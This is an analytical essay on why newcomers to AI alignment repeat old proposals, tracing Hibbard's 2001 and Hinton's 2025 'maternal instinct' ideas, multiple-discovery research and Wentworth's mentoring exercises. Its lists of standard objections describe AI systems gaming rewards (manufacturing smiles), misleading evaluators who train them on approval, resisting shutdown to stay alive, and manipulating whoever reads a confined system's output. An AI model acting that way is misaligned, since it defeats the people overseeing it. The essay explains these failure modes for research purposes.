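# Why newcomers to AI alignment keep reinventing the same proposals, and what this shows about knowledge transfer

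## The pattern and the rival explanations for it

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend, especially when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers have been publishing proposed solutions since at least 2001. Newcomers often independently come up with proposals that have already been made and criticised. Some possible causes of this repetition are faults in how the field passes on what it knows, while others would remain even if every newcomer could easily find all the earlier work.

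### Maternal instincts, 2001 and 2025

Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, and has warned about where that work may lead since leaving Google in 2023. In August 2025, at an industry conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. Egan reported his reasoning in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Companies hope to keep AI systems submissive, but Hinton expects this to fail because systems much smarter than people will find ways around any restraint. He concluded that the systems need to care about people. He said a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He did not know how to build such instincts technically and urged researchers to work on it.

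Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had suggested something very close to this 24 years earlier. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a short column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*, also began by giving up on control. Laws for robots are ambiguous, he argued, and he did not want to face a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines whose innate emotion was love for all humans, and he described how to get them. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire the finished recogniser into a more capable machine as its source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The capable machine would also learn to forecast human happiness and treat the forecasts as rewards. Hibbard saw one trap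 himself: a reward for average happiness might reinforce behaviour that kills unhappy people. "Our model should be the love of a mother for her children," he wrote, because a mother values each child. The comparison was no passing phrase, since it returns in his undated slides, *What is This Thing Called Love?*

In 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, circulated a draft book chapter that raised the objection. A machine with Hibbard's reward is rewarded most for producing whatever scores highest on the recogniser, and a smile is much easier to manufacture than a happy person. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and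 that such pictures would never fool it. He added that he had revised the design in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning, with people's agreement as its reward.

Hibbard's answer deals with only part of the objection. A recogniser that is accurate on the faces people have seen so far may still misclassify objects that nobody has thought of yet. And even a flawless detector of happy expressions would reward a machine for producing them by any means. Hibbard still disagreed six years later. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he called the standard doubts about machines learning human values "overly pessimistic", arguing that people learn each other's values well enough when they stay close for a long time.

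Hinton added arguments for this idea but left out the technical mechanism. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as expecting any smart system to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. The maternal drive is meant to keep these subgoals from working against people. He also addressed why a machine able to rewrite itself would keep the drive, a question Hibbard's column leaves out. In a Tenerife talk described in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he answered that a mother may long for sleep when her baby cries but would still not want to lose the instinct, because she knows that the baby would suffer. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that in Toronto the same year he said the caring systems would also protect people from rogue ones, and called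 the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) describes the proposal as theoretical and notes that researchers have no reliable method for training the drive. The old objection applies again here, because a trainer can reward only observable signs of care, not care itself. In one of the Toronto slides that BetaKit quotes, the AI wants humans "to be happy". Turning that into a reward signal will require something like Hibbard's recogniser.

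It is unclear whether Hinton knew of Hibbard. Egan, Rogelberg and BetaKit mention no earlier proposal in their accounts of his talks, but reporters tend to cut references early, so the omission is weak evidence about what he said on stage and weaker still about what he has read. Egan reports that when Hinton was asked what he would have done differently in his career, he said "I wish I'd thought about safety issues, too". He came to alignment late, from the top of a neighbouring field. "Newcomer" here describes how long someone has worked on alignment, not their ability.

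One colleague, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did claim priority for himself. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his LinkedIn comment that Hinton was offering "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". LeCun meant an architecture in which a system can act only towards objectives that people give it, within hard-wired guardrails. He was earlier, having presented the approach in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), more than a year before Hinton's talk. His claim that the two proposals are the same is weaker, because Hinton wants empathy, one of the two guardrails LeCun considers essential, but says the other, submission to humans, will fail.

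### What counts as reinvention

An alignment proposal is a stated method or design meant to solve the alignment problem or a large part of it. A known failure mode is a way a proposal can fail that someone had already published when the later proposer wrote. A published objection is not necessarily correct; Hibbard read Yudkowsky's and thought it was wrong. Reinvention means independently arriving at a proposal that someone else has already made.

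Whoever applies the definition has to judge how similar two proposals must be to count as the same. Hibbard, LeCun and Hinton all proposed the same idea if it is described broadly as hard-wired concern for people, but only Hibbard's proposal fits a description that includes the training procedure. Any count of reinventions therefore depends on how detailed the descriptions are, and broad ones inflate it. Broad descriptions also make objections look more general than they are, because an argument that defeats one version may not apply to a similar one.

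A repeated proposal can have three quite different histories:

- The later proposer did not know the earlier work. This is the natural guess for Hinton and Hibbard, though nobody has established it.
- The later proposer knew the earlier work and did not recognise the match, perhaps because it came in another vocabulary or served another purpose. If LeCun is right about the resemblance, this may be the better guess for him and Hinton, who have been colleagues for decades.
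- Two people worked at the same time. Historians of science call this multiple discovery, and here nothing yet existed for anyone to pass on. The gap of 24 years rules it out for Hibbard and Hinton.

Someone who knows a proposal and its standard objection, and repeats the proposal because they reject the objection, has not reinvented it. Hibbard was in this position after 2006. To an outsider, this can look much like the other cases, since a citation may be missing in any of them.

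Whether a newcomer knew the literature is rarely a yes-or-no matter, and conversation sometimes reveals more about it than a citation list. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* is a forum post by a mother of two who describes herself as an outsider to the field. She rejects Hinton's picture of motherhood as a stereotype and proposes building AI around trust and the repair of broken trust. One commenter asked how this differed from the older idea of a "Friendly AI". She answered that a Friendly AI maximises a fixed utility function, while hers would revise its priorities as people corrected it. Another commenter told her about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, "in case you aren't aware of it". This is a formal scheme in which a machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it through their interaction. So she knew one piece of the earlier work well enough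 to explain how her proposal differed, but may never have come across the piece closest to her own idea.

### Six proposals that recur

The maternal version is fairly rare. The proposals below are much more common, and each is listed with the objection that people in the field usually give first.

- Confine the AI so that it cannot act on the outside world. Its output must reach someone if it is to be useful, and a capable system can influence whoever reads it.
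- Let the AI only answer questions. People act on the answers, so a system that gives persuasive or subtly wrong ones still shapes what happens.
- Build the AI to accept being switched off. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.
- Train the AI on human approval. It learns to produce what evaluators approve of, which includes things that mislead them.
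- Let the AI infer human values from human behaviour. People act against their own values through error and weakness, and behaviour alone does not reveal which acts were the mistakes.
- Have one AI do the work of aligning another, which by one mentor's guess is where about three quarters of newcomers from machine learning start. Somebody must then trust the helper, or check its work on a problem they could not solve themselves.

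None of these one-line objections settles the matter, and several of the proposals have led to serious research programmes. Hibbard's scheme resembles training on approval, but uses happy faces instead of good ratings. Hinton states the shutdown objection when he says that any AI agent "will try to stay alive", and he uses it as a premise for a different proposal.

### Four explanations

The transmission explanation is that people reinvent proposals because earlier work is hard to find, badly written up, unpublished or unread. Hibbard's case fits this explanation well. He published in a graphics periodical and defended himself on mailing lists, and a specialist in neural networks had little reason to look in either place.

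The learning explanation is that people reinvent proposals because researchers come to understand why an idea fails by working it through. The objections listed above are easier to agree with than to use. A person can accept that a system trained for approval will learn to win approval, then propose rewarding it for happiness without noticing that the same argument applies. If this is typical, working on doomed proposals is part of a researcher's training, and the field should expect each generation to do it.

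According to the obviousness explanation, the problem itself suggests the same few ideas to anyone who meets it, informed or not. If motherhood is the only model of the weak steering the strong, as Hinton says, then anyone who looks for a model will find it, in 2001 or in 2025. A commenter on the forum post offered house cats as the closest example of a weaker animal managing a cleverer one, but noted that cats do it largely by co-opting the maternal instinct. The objections may be just as obvious. In TechCentral.ie's summary, the philosopher Paul Thagard argues against Hinton that machines lack the chemistry and physiology behind maternal care. He adds that they could at best simulate it, which guarantees nothing once incentives change. The biological point is a separate argument, but the point about simulation is close to Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, that a system can produce the outward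 signs of something without the thing itself.

Lastly, the incentive explanation is that people reinvent proposals because they are rewarded more for having their own idea than for building on someone else's. A proposal with a new name can earn its author a talk, a grant or a job, while a careful account of why a proposal from 2001 fails will usually earn less. Hinton has little need for the credit, but the press in several countries covered his image of the AI mother and would not have covered a literature review.

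His case is compatible with all four explanations, and more detail about one person is unlikely to distinguish between them. The explanations differ in what else they imply about people who reinvent proposals.

| | Transmission | Learning | Obviousness | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people who have read the earlier work still repeat it? | Rarely, if the write-up was clear | Often, until they have worked it through | The idea still occurs to them, but they recognise it as old | Yes, often under a new name |
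| Do experienced researchers repeat it? | Seldom in their own area, more often outside it | Seldom, once they have been through it | Yes, as a first thought | Yes, while originality pays |
| How soon do people drop the idea? | Soon after someone shows them the objection | Only after they have found the failure for themselves | No clear prediction | Late, when it stops bringing rewards |
| What does better documentation change? | Reinvention falls sharply | Little, unless it makes readers do the work | First ideas stay the same; fewer people publish them | Little, unless credit changes too |
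| Do those who reinvented do better afterwards? | No, they lost time | Yes, better than people who only read | No difference | No gain in understanding, perhaps a better career |

These are tendencies, so a defender of any column can explain away some contrary evidence. If a well-read person repeats an old idea, someone who favours transmission can say the write-up was poor, and sometimes that will be true. The row on documentation is harder to explain away, because it concerns what happens when the write-up improves. The last row is less decisive for learning than it looks, because people who invent a proposal unaided may have been abler or more stubborn from the start. Their later success proves little unless someone has compared them with similar people who were told the answer.

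Several explanations can apply to the same case. A newcomer may think of an idea because it is obvious, publish it because nobody told them it was old, and keep it for two years because they had not yet understood the objection for themselves. The desire for credit may persuade them to rename the idea rather than give it up. It is useful to ask which explanation matters most, since each calls for a different remedy.

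Repetition matters to anyone who pays for alignment research or wants to enter it, because it lowers the chance that any proposal succeeds. Suppose each proposal has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, independent of the others. If ten newcomers each pursue a different proposal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If they pursue only three proposals between them, it is about 14 per cent. If they all pursue the same one, it is 5 per cent, and nine of the ten salaries have added very little.

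Where poor transmission is the main cause, progress is limited by how well people share earlier work. A good survey article, or a search tool that finds Hibbard's column for someone who knows only Hinton's vocabulary, would take little effort and would lead the ten people to work on different ideas. Where learning or obviousness is the main cause, progress is limited by how quickly a person can see what is wrong with a first idea and get to a second or a third. Practice and sharp critics then help much more than documents do. Neither limit applies under the incentive explanation, because the people concerned may already know and understand the earlier work. Funders, employers and readers would have to change what they reward.

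## How much reinvention to expect: models of multiple discovery

Ideas come up more than once in every field, even those with good journals and diligent readers. So when newcomers to alignment repeat old proposals, this is evidence of poor transmission only if they do it more often than well-informed people would in their place. For about a century, sociologists of science have tried to work out how much repetition is normal.

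### Lists of multiples

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any particular inventor. They said further research could extend the list "considerably" (quoted in Heleo, an online magazine).

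In 1961 Robert Merton, a pioneer of the sociology of science, argued that a discovery with only one discoverer is the case that needs explaining, because all discoveries "are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Many multiples leave no record, since a scientist who reads that somebody else has the result usually drops the project. One of Merton's better arguments, summarised by the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists would have little reason to worry so much about priority if they did not expect others to make the same discovery soon. Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. But almost nothing could count against the hypothesis, because a discovery with one known discoverer fits it as well as a discovery with five.

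Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "multiple" for both simultaneous discoveries and cases in which a scientist finds something that somebody else found years before. Mathematics has many cases of the second kind. Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619, and Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, counts at least three rediscoveries, the latest by an Italian entomologist in 1907. By Merton's definition, Hibbard and Hinton would also count as a multiple if Hinton did not know of the earlier column.

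Multiple discovery, Merton's subject, was itself discovered repeatedly. Writers had been remarking for at least a century and a half that discoveries come in multiples (his list includes Comte, Engels and Einstein), but hardly anyone had developed the idea, which he described as seemingly "condemned to repetition without extension". He argued that scientists value both originality and modesty, so quarrels over priority embarrass them, and they mention the facts and move on. He did not blame poor access to the earlier statements. If he was right, a literature can keep repeating an idea for reasons that better access to earlier work would not fix.

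Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on the question, that the lists of multiple discoveries prove only that multiples can happen, not how often they do, because nobody who compiled one also counted the ideas that occurred to a single person. Merton admitted that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

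Merton drew a practical lesson from that gap. On a hard problem, he argued, a solution may be likely only if extra people work on it, so a funder who cuts duplication can also prevent the discovery. This qualifies the earlier calculation about ten newcomers, which gives a proposal the same chance of success however many people work on it. Repetition also gives a neglected idea another chance to be considered, as Hinton's talks did for the maternal machine.

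### Price's orchard

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a way to calculate chance overlap. In his model, 1,000 pickers each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. A given picker misses a given apple with probability 999/1,000, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. The number of pickers per apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. If λ is the average number of pickers per apple, the chance that exactly k pickers reach for a given apple is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!.

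With λ = 1, about 368 apples go to nobody, 368 to one picker and 264 to two or more. The overlap is greater when counted by picker, since only 368 pickers have an apple to themselves and the other 632 share one.

Price's pickers cannot see one another, so 632 is the overlap that results from chance without any communication. There would be less overlap if pickers could see which apples were free, and more if they all preferred the same branch. The second effect probably matters more for alignment. For illustration, suppose 100 apples hang low enough to attract half the pickers, while the other half choose at random among the remaining 900.

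| | All apples equally attractive | 100 apples attract half the pickers |
|---|---|---|
| Apples that nobody picks | 368 | 517 |
| Apples with one picker | 368 | 290 |
| Apples with two or more pickers | 264 | 193 |
| Pickers who share an apple | 632 | 710 |

More people now duplicate somebody else's choice, but fewer apples are picked by several people, because the duplication is concentrated on a small number of them. Two critics could therefore report opposite trends from the same facts if one counted repeated proposals and the other counted the people repeating them. The number of apples nobody picks also rises by about 40 per cent, which is the more serious loss if one of them was worth having.

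The same effect appears when we compare people in pairs. If idea i occurs to a share pᵢ of newcomers, two newcomers chosen at random have the same idea with probability Σpᵢ², the sum of the squared shares. With ten equally popular ideas, this is 0.10. If three quarters of newcomers have one idea and the rest are split equally among nine others, it is 0.57. This is the birthday problem with some birthdays more common than others. Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) worked out this version, along with matches among more than two people, in *Methods for Studying Coincidences*.

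Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who has written on multiple discovery since the 1970s, bases his theory of scientific creativity on chance. In his account, researchers combine ideas more or less at random, and logic, genius and the spirit of the age matter mainly by helping or constraining that process. Many attempts, each with a small chance of success, again produce a Poisson distribution. This is hard to reconcile with Ogburn and Thomas's claim that discoveries are inevitable. For a discovery to be 99 per cent certain under the Poisson formula, λ must be about 4.6, and then roughly 94 discoveries in every 100 would have more than one discoverer.

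The orchard analogy has also been reinvented. The forum post *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?* compares researchers to a hungry crowd in an orchard, all going for the nearest fruit, and does not mention Price. Its version describes a crowded field better than Price's does, because its gatherers can see the fruit.

### Measured rates of anticipation

Modern studies have tried to estimate how often multiple discovery happens. Clancy reports that in 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American academics whether another scientist had ever published their discovery before they did. *Competition in Science* (1974), Hagstrom's account of the results, reports that more than 60 per cent said yes and about a third were worried about it happening to their current work.

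That is a figure for whole careers. Clancy points to a more useful one from the same survey, in which 1.2 per cent of respondents said that somebody had already beaten them on their current project. If people were on average halfway through, the risk for a complete project is about 2.5 per cent. This is compatible with the career figure, since a scientist who finishes 40 projects at that risk has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

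Hill and Stein, whose work Clancy also describes, had better data. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally deposit each finished model in a shared databank, where it usually stays confidential until publication. The deposits let Hill and Stein identify teams that had finished the same work without knowing of each other, including teams that a search of published papers might miss. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

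Other methods give different rates. Painter and colleagues found that 5.6 per cent of the technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and lasted first appeared in two or more papers in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate, because one author may have written several of the papers. Patent disputes give a much lower rate. The United States patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02 per cent of the some 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period.

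Every race with a loser also has a winner, so a 2.5 per cent risk of losing means that about 5 per cent of projects overlap with another. In Price's terms, chance alone would produce this overlap if 1,000 pickers faced about 20,000 apples. Far fewer apples would produce the same overlap if the pickers watched one another carefully. The overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and nobody knows how many apples there are.

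Averages also understate how many researchers crowd onto the most promising problems. Hill and Stein predicted how much attention each protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before starting work, and found many more teams working on the structures with high predictions. The busiest group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Among the scientists Hagstrom studied, the most cited were also more likely to have been beaten to a result.

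Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, a rate he assumes for important ideas but has not measured, that chance falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that ideas whose importance people can see in advance will probably have several discoverers, and that most others may have only one.

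Wars offer a test of Merton's claim, because scientists cannot abandon a project over a foreign result that never reaches them. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that during the First World War the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. Soviet and American mathematics also drifted apart in the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis recalled being stumped by a problem for 20 years, then asking a Soviet colleague about it and learning that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. If other scientists would have made every ordinary discovery independently, the separated camps should have kept duplicating each other's work. War also changes what governments want from scientists, so the evidence is imperfect, but it makes Merton's claim hard to accept for ordinary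 results.

One change in patent law comes close to testing what better documentation does. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but it later began to publish most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues compared applicants just before and just after the change and found that earlier publication reduced the number of new applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Clancy infers that most reinvention in patent applications does not come from a lack of access to earlier work.

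That inference is sound for access to earlier work, but the transmission explanation also covers work that people could have read and did not. Publishing an application makes no difference to an inventor who never searches the files. Some of the colliding applicants may also have known about the earlier patent and tried to work around it. The result therefore suggests that publication alone may achieve little, but it doesn't show what would happen if inventors read more.

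### Why first proposals overlap more than finished discoveries

A rate of 2 or 3 per cent is probably a poor guide for alignment, because it describes finished research. Finding a protein's structure takes months of laboratory work, while a person can think of an alignment proposal in an afternoon. Whitty suggests that simultaneous discovery is less likely when a result needs heavy technical machinery. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson made a conjecture about colouring graphs, and Fisk made the same one independently at the same time. This doesn't surprise Whitty, since anyone at the cutting edge of the subject might have made it. The proof came in 1998, in the thesis of a doctoral student whose supervisor was a leading exponent of a difficult new method, and Whitty thinks the chance of a second proof that year was "very remote". Most newcomers' proposals resemble the conjecture, in that people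 can think of them without such machinery.

A solved problem also stops attracting people. Once a proof is published, mathematicians who hear of it look for something else to prove, as if the apple in Price's analogy had been picked. But an objection to an alignment proposal leaves the problem unsolved, and the proposal still looks like a way to solve it to the next person who arrives. We should therefore expect a higher baseline rate of reinvention for ideas that people think have failed than for ideas that worked, even among people who communicate equally well.

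Reinvention is also more likely in a growing field. The graph theorist Frank Harary, whom Whitty quotes, thought independent discovery "probably more the rule than the exception" in a field expanding as quickly as his. Whitty attributes this to the many clever people such a field draws in, who are likely to uncover the same basic truths independently. Alignment had a handful of writers in 2001 and now employs people full time, so the number of people who have come to the problem as newcomers is much larger than it was then.

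Work can be forgotten for reasons other than bad communication. In 1979 O'Nan and Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, but Camille Jordan had published most of the theorem in 1870. Peter Cameron, whom Whitty cites, suspects that people neglected Jordan's version because it had little use until mathematicians could combine it with a much larger result a century later. Something similar may have happened to Hibbard's column, which appeared when few people expected to need a caring superintelligence soon.

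### A model for newcomers

A small model shows how these influences combine in what an experienced reader of an alignment forum sees:

visible duplicates = N × c × u × p

N is the number of newcomers in a year, c is the share of them who think of the common idea, u is the share of those who do not know the standard objection, and p is the share of those who then post the idea. In the illustration below, c is the mentor's guess for the idea of having one AI align another, and the other values are invented.

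| | N | c | u | p | Visible duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small field | 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 19 |
| Larger, better-informed field | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 75 |

The number of duplicates quadruples even though the share of people unaware of the objection falls from a half to a fifth. Someone who had read the forum throughout could easily conclude that the field was getting worse at passing on knowledge, when it was getting much better. Dividing by the number of newcomers corrects this mistake, since duplicates fall from 19 to 7.5 per 100 newcomers.

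For the raw count to stay level, u has to fall by the same factor as N rises. If the intake grew by 25 per cent a year, the unaware share would have to shrink by a fifth every year, and a tenfold increase would require it to fall from 50 per cent to 5. Few fields could teach newcomers that quickly. *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?* illustrates the difficulty with its only data, a plot of Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries. The number on the list rises with population, but the post calls the result inconclusive.

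Three of the factors belong to explanations already on the table. Obviousness raises c, poor transmission raises u, and rewards for having an idea of one's own raise p. The learning explanation has no place in the formula, because it concerns people who have read the objection and put the idea forward anyway. If r is the share of informed people who do this, the formula becomes:

visible duplicates = N × c × p × [u + (1 − u) × r]

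Setting r at 0.25 in the larger field doubles the number of duplicates, from 75 to 150. Half of them come from people who had read the objection, but a forum reader can't tell which half unless the posters say what they have read. Even perfect documentation, with u at zero, would leave about 94 duplicates.

A count of duplicates therefore depends on five unknowns. To draw a conclusion about transmission from it, one needs N, which forums rarely record, though a contest with a fixed list of entries comes closer to supplying it. Estimating c requires people who have not yet read anything on the subject, because reading may change which ideas occur to them. Reference lists give a rough idea of u, as they do in medicine, where trial reports often omit earlier trials. However, an author may leave out work they know. Estimating p, the share who post, requires data from newcomers who kept their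 idea to themselves as well as from those who published it.

Some of this data would be easy to collect. A training programme could estimate c and u for its own intake by asking participants on the first day to write down their best proposal and list what they had read. Measuring r would take longer, because someone has to show participants the objection and check some months later who is still working on the idea.

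## Mentors' reports: the same first ideas, and what became of them

The figure of three quarters in that model comes from one person's impression of the newcomers he had met. That person is John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was training new people in 2022. *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022) responds to people who wanted funders to support nearly everyone willing to try alignment research, much as venture capitalists back many companies in the hope that a few succeed. Wentworth argued that this strategy needs largely independent bets, which newcomers don't provide because most of them begin with the same few ideas.

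### One mentor's estimates

In his account, people's first ideas depend on what they already know. He guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another system's internals, pointing out problems in another system's plans, or helping people design an aligned system. Newcomers who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to propose training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Those who like theory, or have a background in older kinds of AI, tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers what goals would explain it. Some reinvent its cooperative form instead.

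Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of the cooperative form. He posted it in 2020, from notes he had made in about 2016 and 2017. The cooperative form itself was published in 2016, so his case may be closer to simultaneous discovery than to the 24-year gap between Hibbard and Hinton.

This pattern supports the obviousness explanation, but the problem alone can't be suggesting the ideas, or everybody would start in the same place. People seem to reach for the tool they know best, so engineers who train models propose training another one. Wentworth also thought that people started from even worse ideas before Yudkowsky's "Sequences", a long series of essays from the late 2000s, and that "the waterline has risen somewhat" since. If he is right, reading does change which idea comes first, even though people who have done the same reading still start with similar ideas.

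He also estimated that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to work that is plausibly useful. Experience with neighbouring problems shortens this, and he believed that five years of it had saved him three or four. Philosophers seemed to him to move unusually fast. He expected slow progress from people who spend their time on the technical details of one approach and seldom argue with anyone who sees the problem differently. In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people through MATS, a programme that places newcomers with mentors, and judged that the training had saved the median participant about three years.

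Wentworth called all this "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions", a caution that matters most for the three-year figure. He based that figure on his sense that participants' project ideas were about as good as those of a typical person three years further on. He had no comparison group of similar people who spent the summer elsewhere, so nobody can say how much of the progress would have happened anyway. He was also judging people he had taught. They had spent days learning what he would object to, and would probably have become better at proposing things he liked whether or not their ideas had improved. The five-year figure has a different weakness, because a mentor can follow only the people who stay in touch and can easily forget anyone who gave up after two years.

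By 2024 he was less hopeful about training. He wrote that he had tried it to some extent and now thought there was no substitute for years of technical study. This makes his earlier estimate of three years harder to rely on, though it doesn't quite contradict it, because the estimate was about the quality of people's project ideas and the later remark was about their ability to get anywhere on the hardest problems.

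### How the exercises work

Wentworth thought people progress fastest when they actively look for problems in their own plans, and his exercises give them practice at this. The simplest, builder and breaker, comes from a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, which later became the subject of a prize contest. The builder proposes a way to align an AI. The breaker makes the proposal concrete and describes a situation in which it fails. The builder then repairs the proposal or offers another, and the breaker tries again. One person can play both parts. Someone with no proposal can start as the breaker, by writing down how they expect advanced AI to go wrong, and then look for a fix.

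The alignment game tree extends this to many proposals at once. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes how the 2022 group played it. A proposer lists ideas, and one or more pessimists write criticisms beneath them. The proposer then adds patches beneath the criticisms, and the pessimists attack those too. Players aim for breadth over depth.

*Alignment Game Tree*, an anonymous, undated example, opens with a proposal to have one model learn human values and then use the result to train a second. Three objections follow: nobody would know whether the first model had learned the values properly, the second might not adopt the goal its trainers rewarded, and what it had learned might not carry over to a superhuman intellect. Another branch proposes inspecting networks for their goals and discarding those with bad ones. A newcomer can see several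 of the recurring ideas and the usual objections to them within a page.

To play quickly, people need to know the existing proposals and their weaknesses by heart. *Content and Takeaways* suggests that those who don't should look up descriptions as they play. The exercise therefore mixes reading with working things out, so even if it clearly succeeded, we would not know whether the result supported the transmission explanation or the learning one.

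The most demanding exercise was "train a shoulder John". Wentworth gave participants two days of intensive feedback so that they could learn to predict his objections, and they spent a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. Wentworth did not think most groups should copy it. Nicholas Kross, who replied to the post, had done a version at a conference. He said that this and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky had turned him away from his first ideas. In his case a critic's objections changed his mind quickly, as the transmission explanation predicts, but he heard them in conversation rather than reading them in a document.

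For the rest of the summer, the participants mostly argued with one another. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth describes teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a third person who explained the work and kept discussion going. He encouraged them to change direction, and most did so several times. He later recommended counting these changes as a rough measure of progress, but warned that the measure would stop working once people tried to score well on it. It also doesn't show whether the new idea is any better than the one given up.

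### Were the ideas bad?

Several experienced commenters on the post disagreed with its title. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, did not think the various ways of using AI to align AI were bad ideas. He would tell a newcomer who suggested one that it was an entire research topic and not yet an idea for solving alignment. Kross had come to the same conclusion about his own proposals. On this view, newcomers misjudge the size of what they are proposing, and they can learn from an objection what they would have to work on.

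Another commenter, moridinamael, replied that researchers may drop ideas because success is not guaranteed, when they should drop only those that are guaranteed to fail, and that if nothing is guaranteed to work, the field will end up with underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned at its first known failure mode. Wentworth answered that people confuse a guarantee with robustness. Advanced AI will bring surprises, so a plan that breaks at the first surprise will fail in practice. When a critic describes a case where a plan fails, the case usually represents a whole class of failures, but newcomers often miss this and reply that the particular case is unlikely. He added that people call a question open because nobody has run a formal experiment, though they have plenty of evidence from similar situations.

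Quintin Pope was not persuaded, because he thinks people reason badly without experiments. His example, which was close to Hibbard's machine, was rewarding an AI for making someone smile. He agreed that this was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but he had never seen a clear account of the mechanism that makes it *bound* to fail. Wentworth replied that nobody in such a young field will prove that anything works or fails. He thought researchers should dismiss what looks unlikely and move on, while one or two people take a closer look so that the field doesn't make all the same bets.

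That is a sensible rule for someone who knows the field. But a newcomer can't follow it without knowing whether one or two people are already looking, and someone who has never heard of the earlier work can't tell whether they are the first person on the problem or the hundredth. So even if everyone agrees on how unlikely an idea is, the value of working on it depends partly on whether newcomers hear about earlier work.

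Radford Neal worried that if a mentor rejects one idea after another until the student finds something new, the mentor's reason for rejecting, say, the second idea may be mistaken, and a student used to deferring will not notice. He thought it easier to question an objection in a paper than one from a mentor in person. Wentworth said he gave his students very little feedback on their ideas for this reason. He wanted them to look for holes in their own plans and to practise with peers, whose judgement they would readily question. Neal's point still applies to mentors who teach differently, and it is a reason to value some reinvention, because a person who works through an old proposal without having heard the objection to it provides an independent check on that objection.

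Jan Kulveit worried that newcomers take on a critic's whole way of thinking. He suspected that alignment research had suffered because too many people had a mental model of Yudkowsky and thought in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth replied that he had presented the exercise as building a model of a critic so that participants would keep that model separate from their own views. As evidence, he said that when he disagreed with participants, they sometimes answered, "that's what my John model said". This shows that those participants could disagree with him, but Wentworth admitted that it was not direct evidence of a separate way of thinking, since a person can reject a critic's conclusions and still divide up the problem as the critic does.

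In the exchange that shows the most about knowledge transfer, Chris Leong asked why Wentworth considered these ideas bad. A user called Raemon pointed him to a series of Wentworth's posts that discussed a few of them, but called the posts somewhat rough and thought many were not very comprehensive. Anyone looking in 2022 for the standard objection to the most common first idea could easily have found only a rough outline of it.

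### AI-assisted alignment from 2022 to 2026

The most common of the "bad ideas", using AI to do alignment research, is also the one that well-funded researchers have since pursued furthest. Senior people who knew the objections made it their plan while newcomers were proposing it for the first time. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, published such a plan in 2022. In 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

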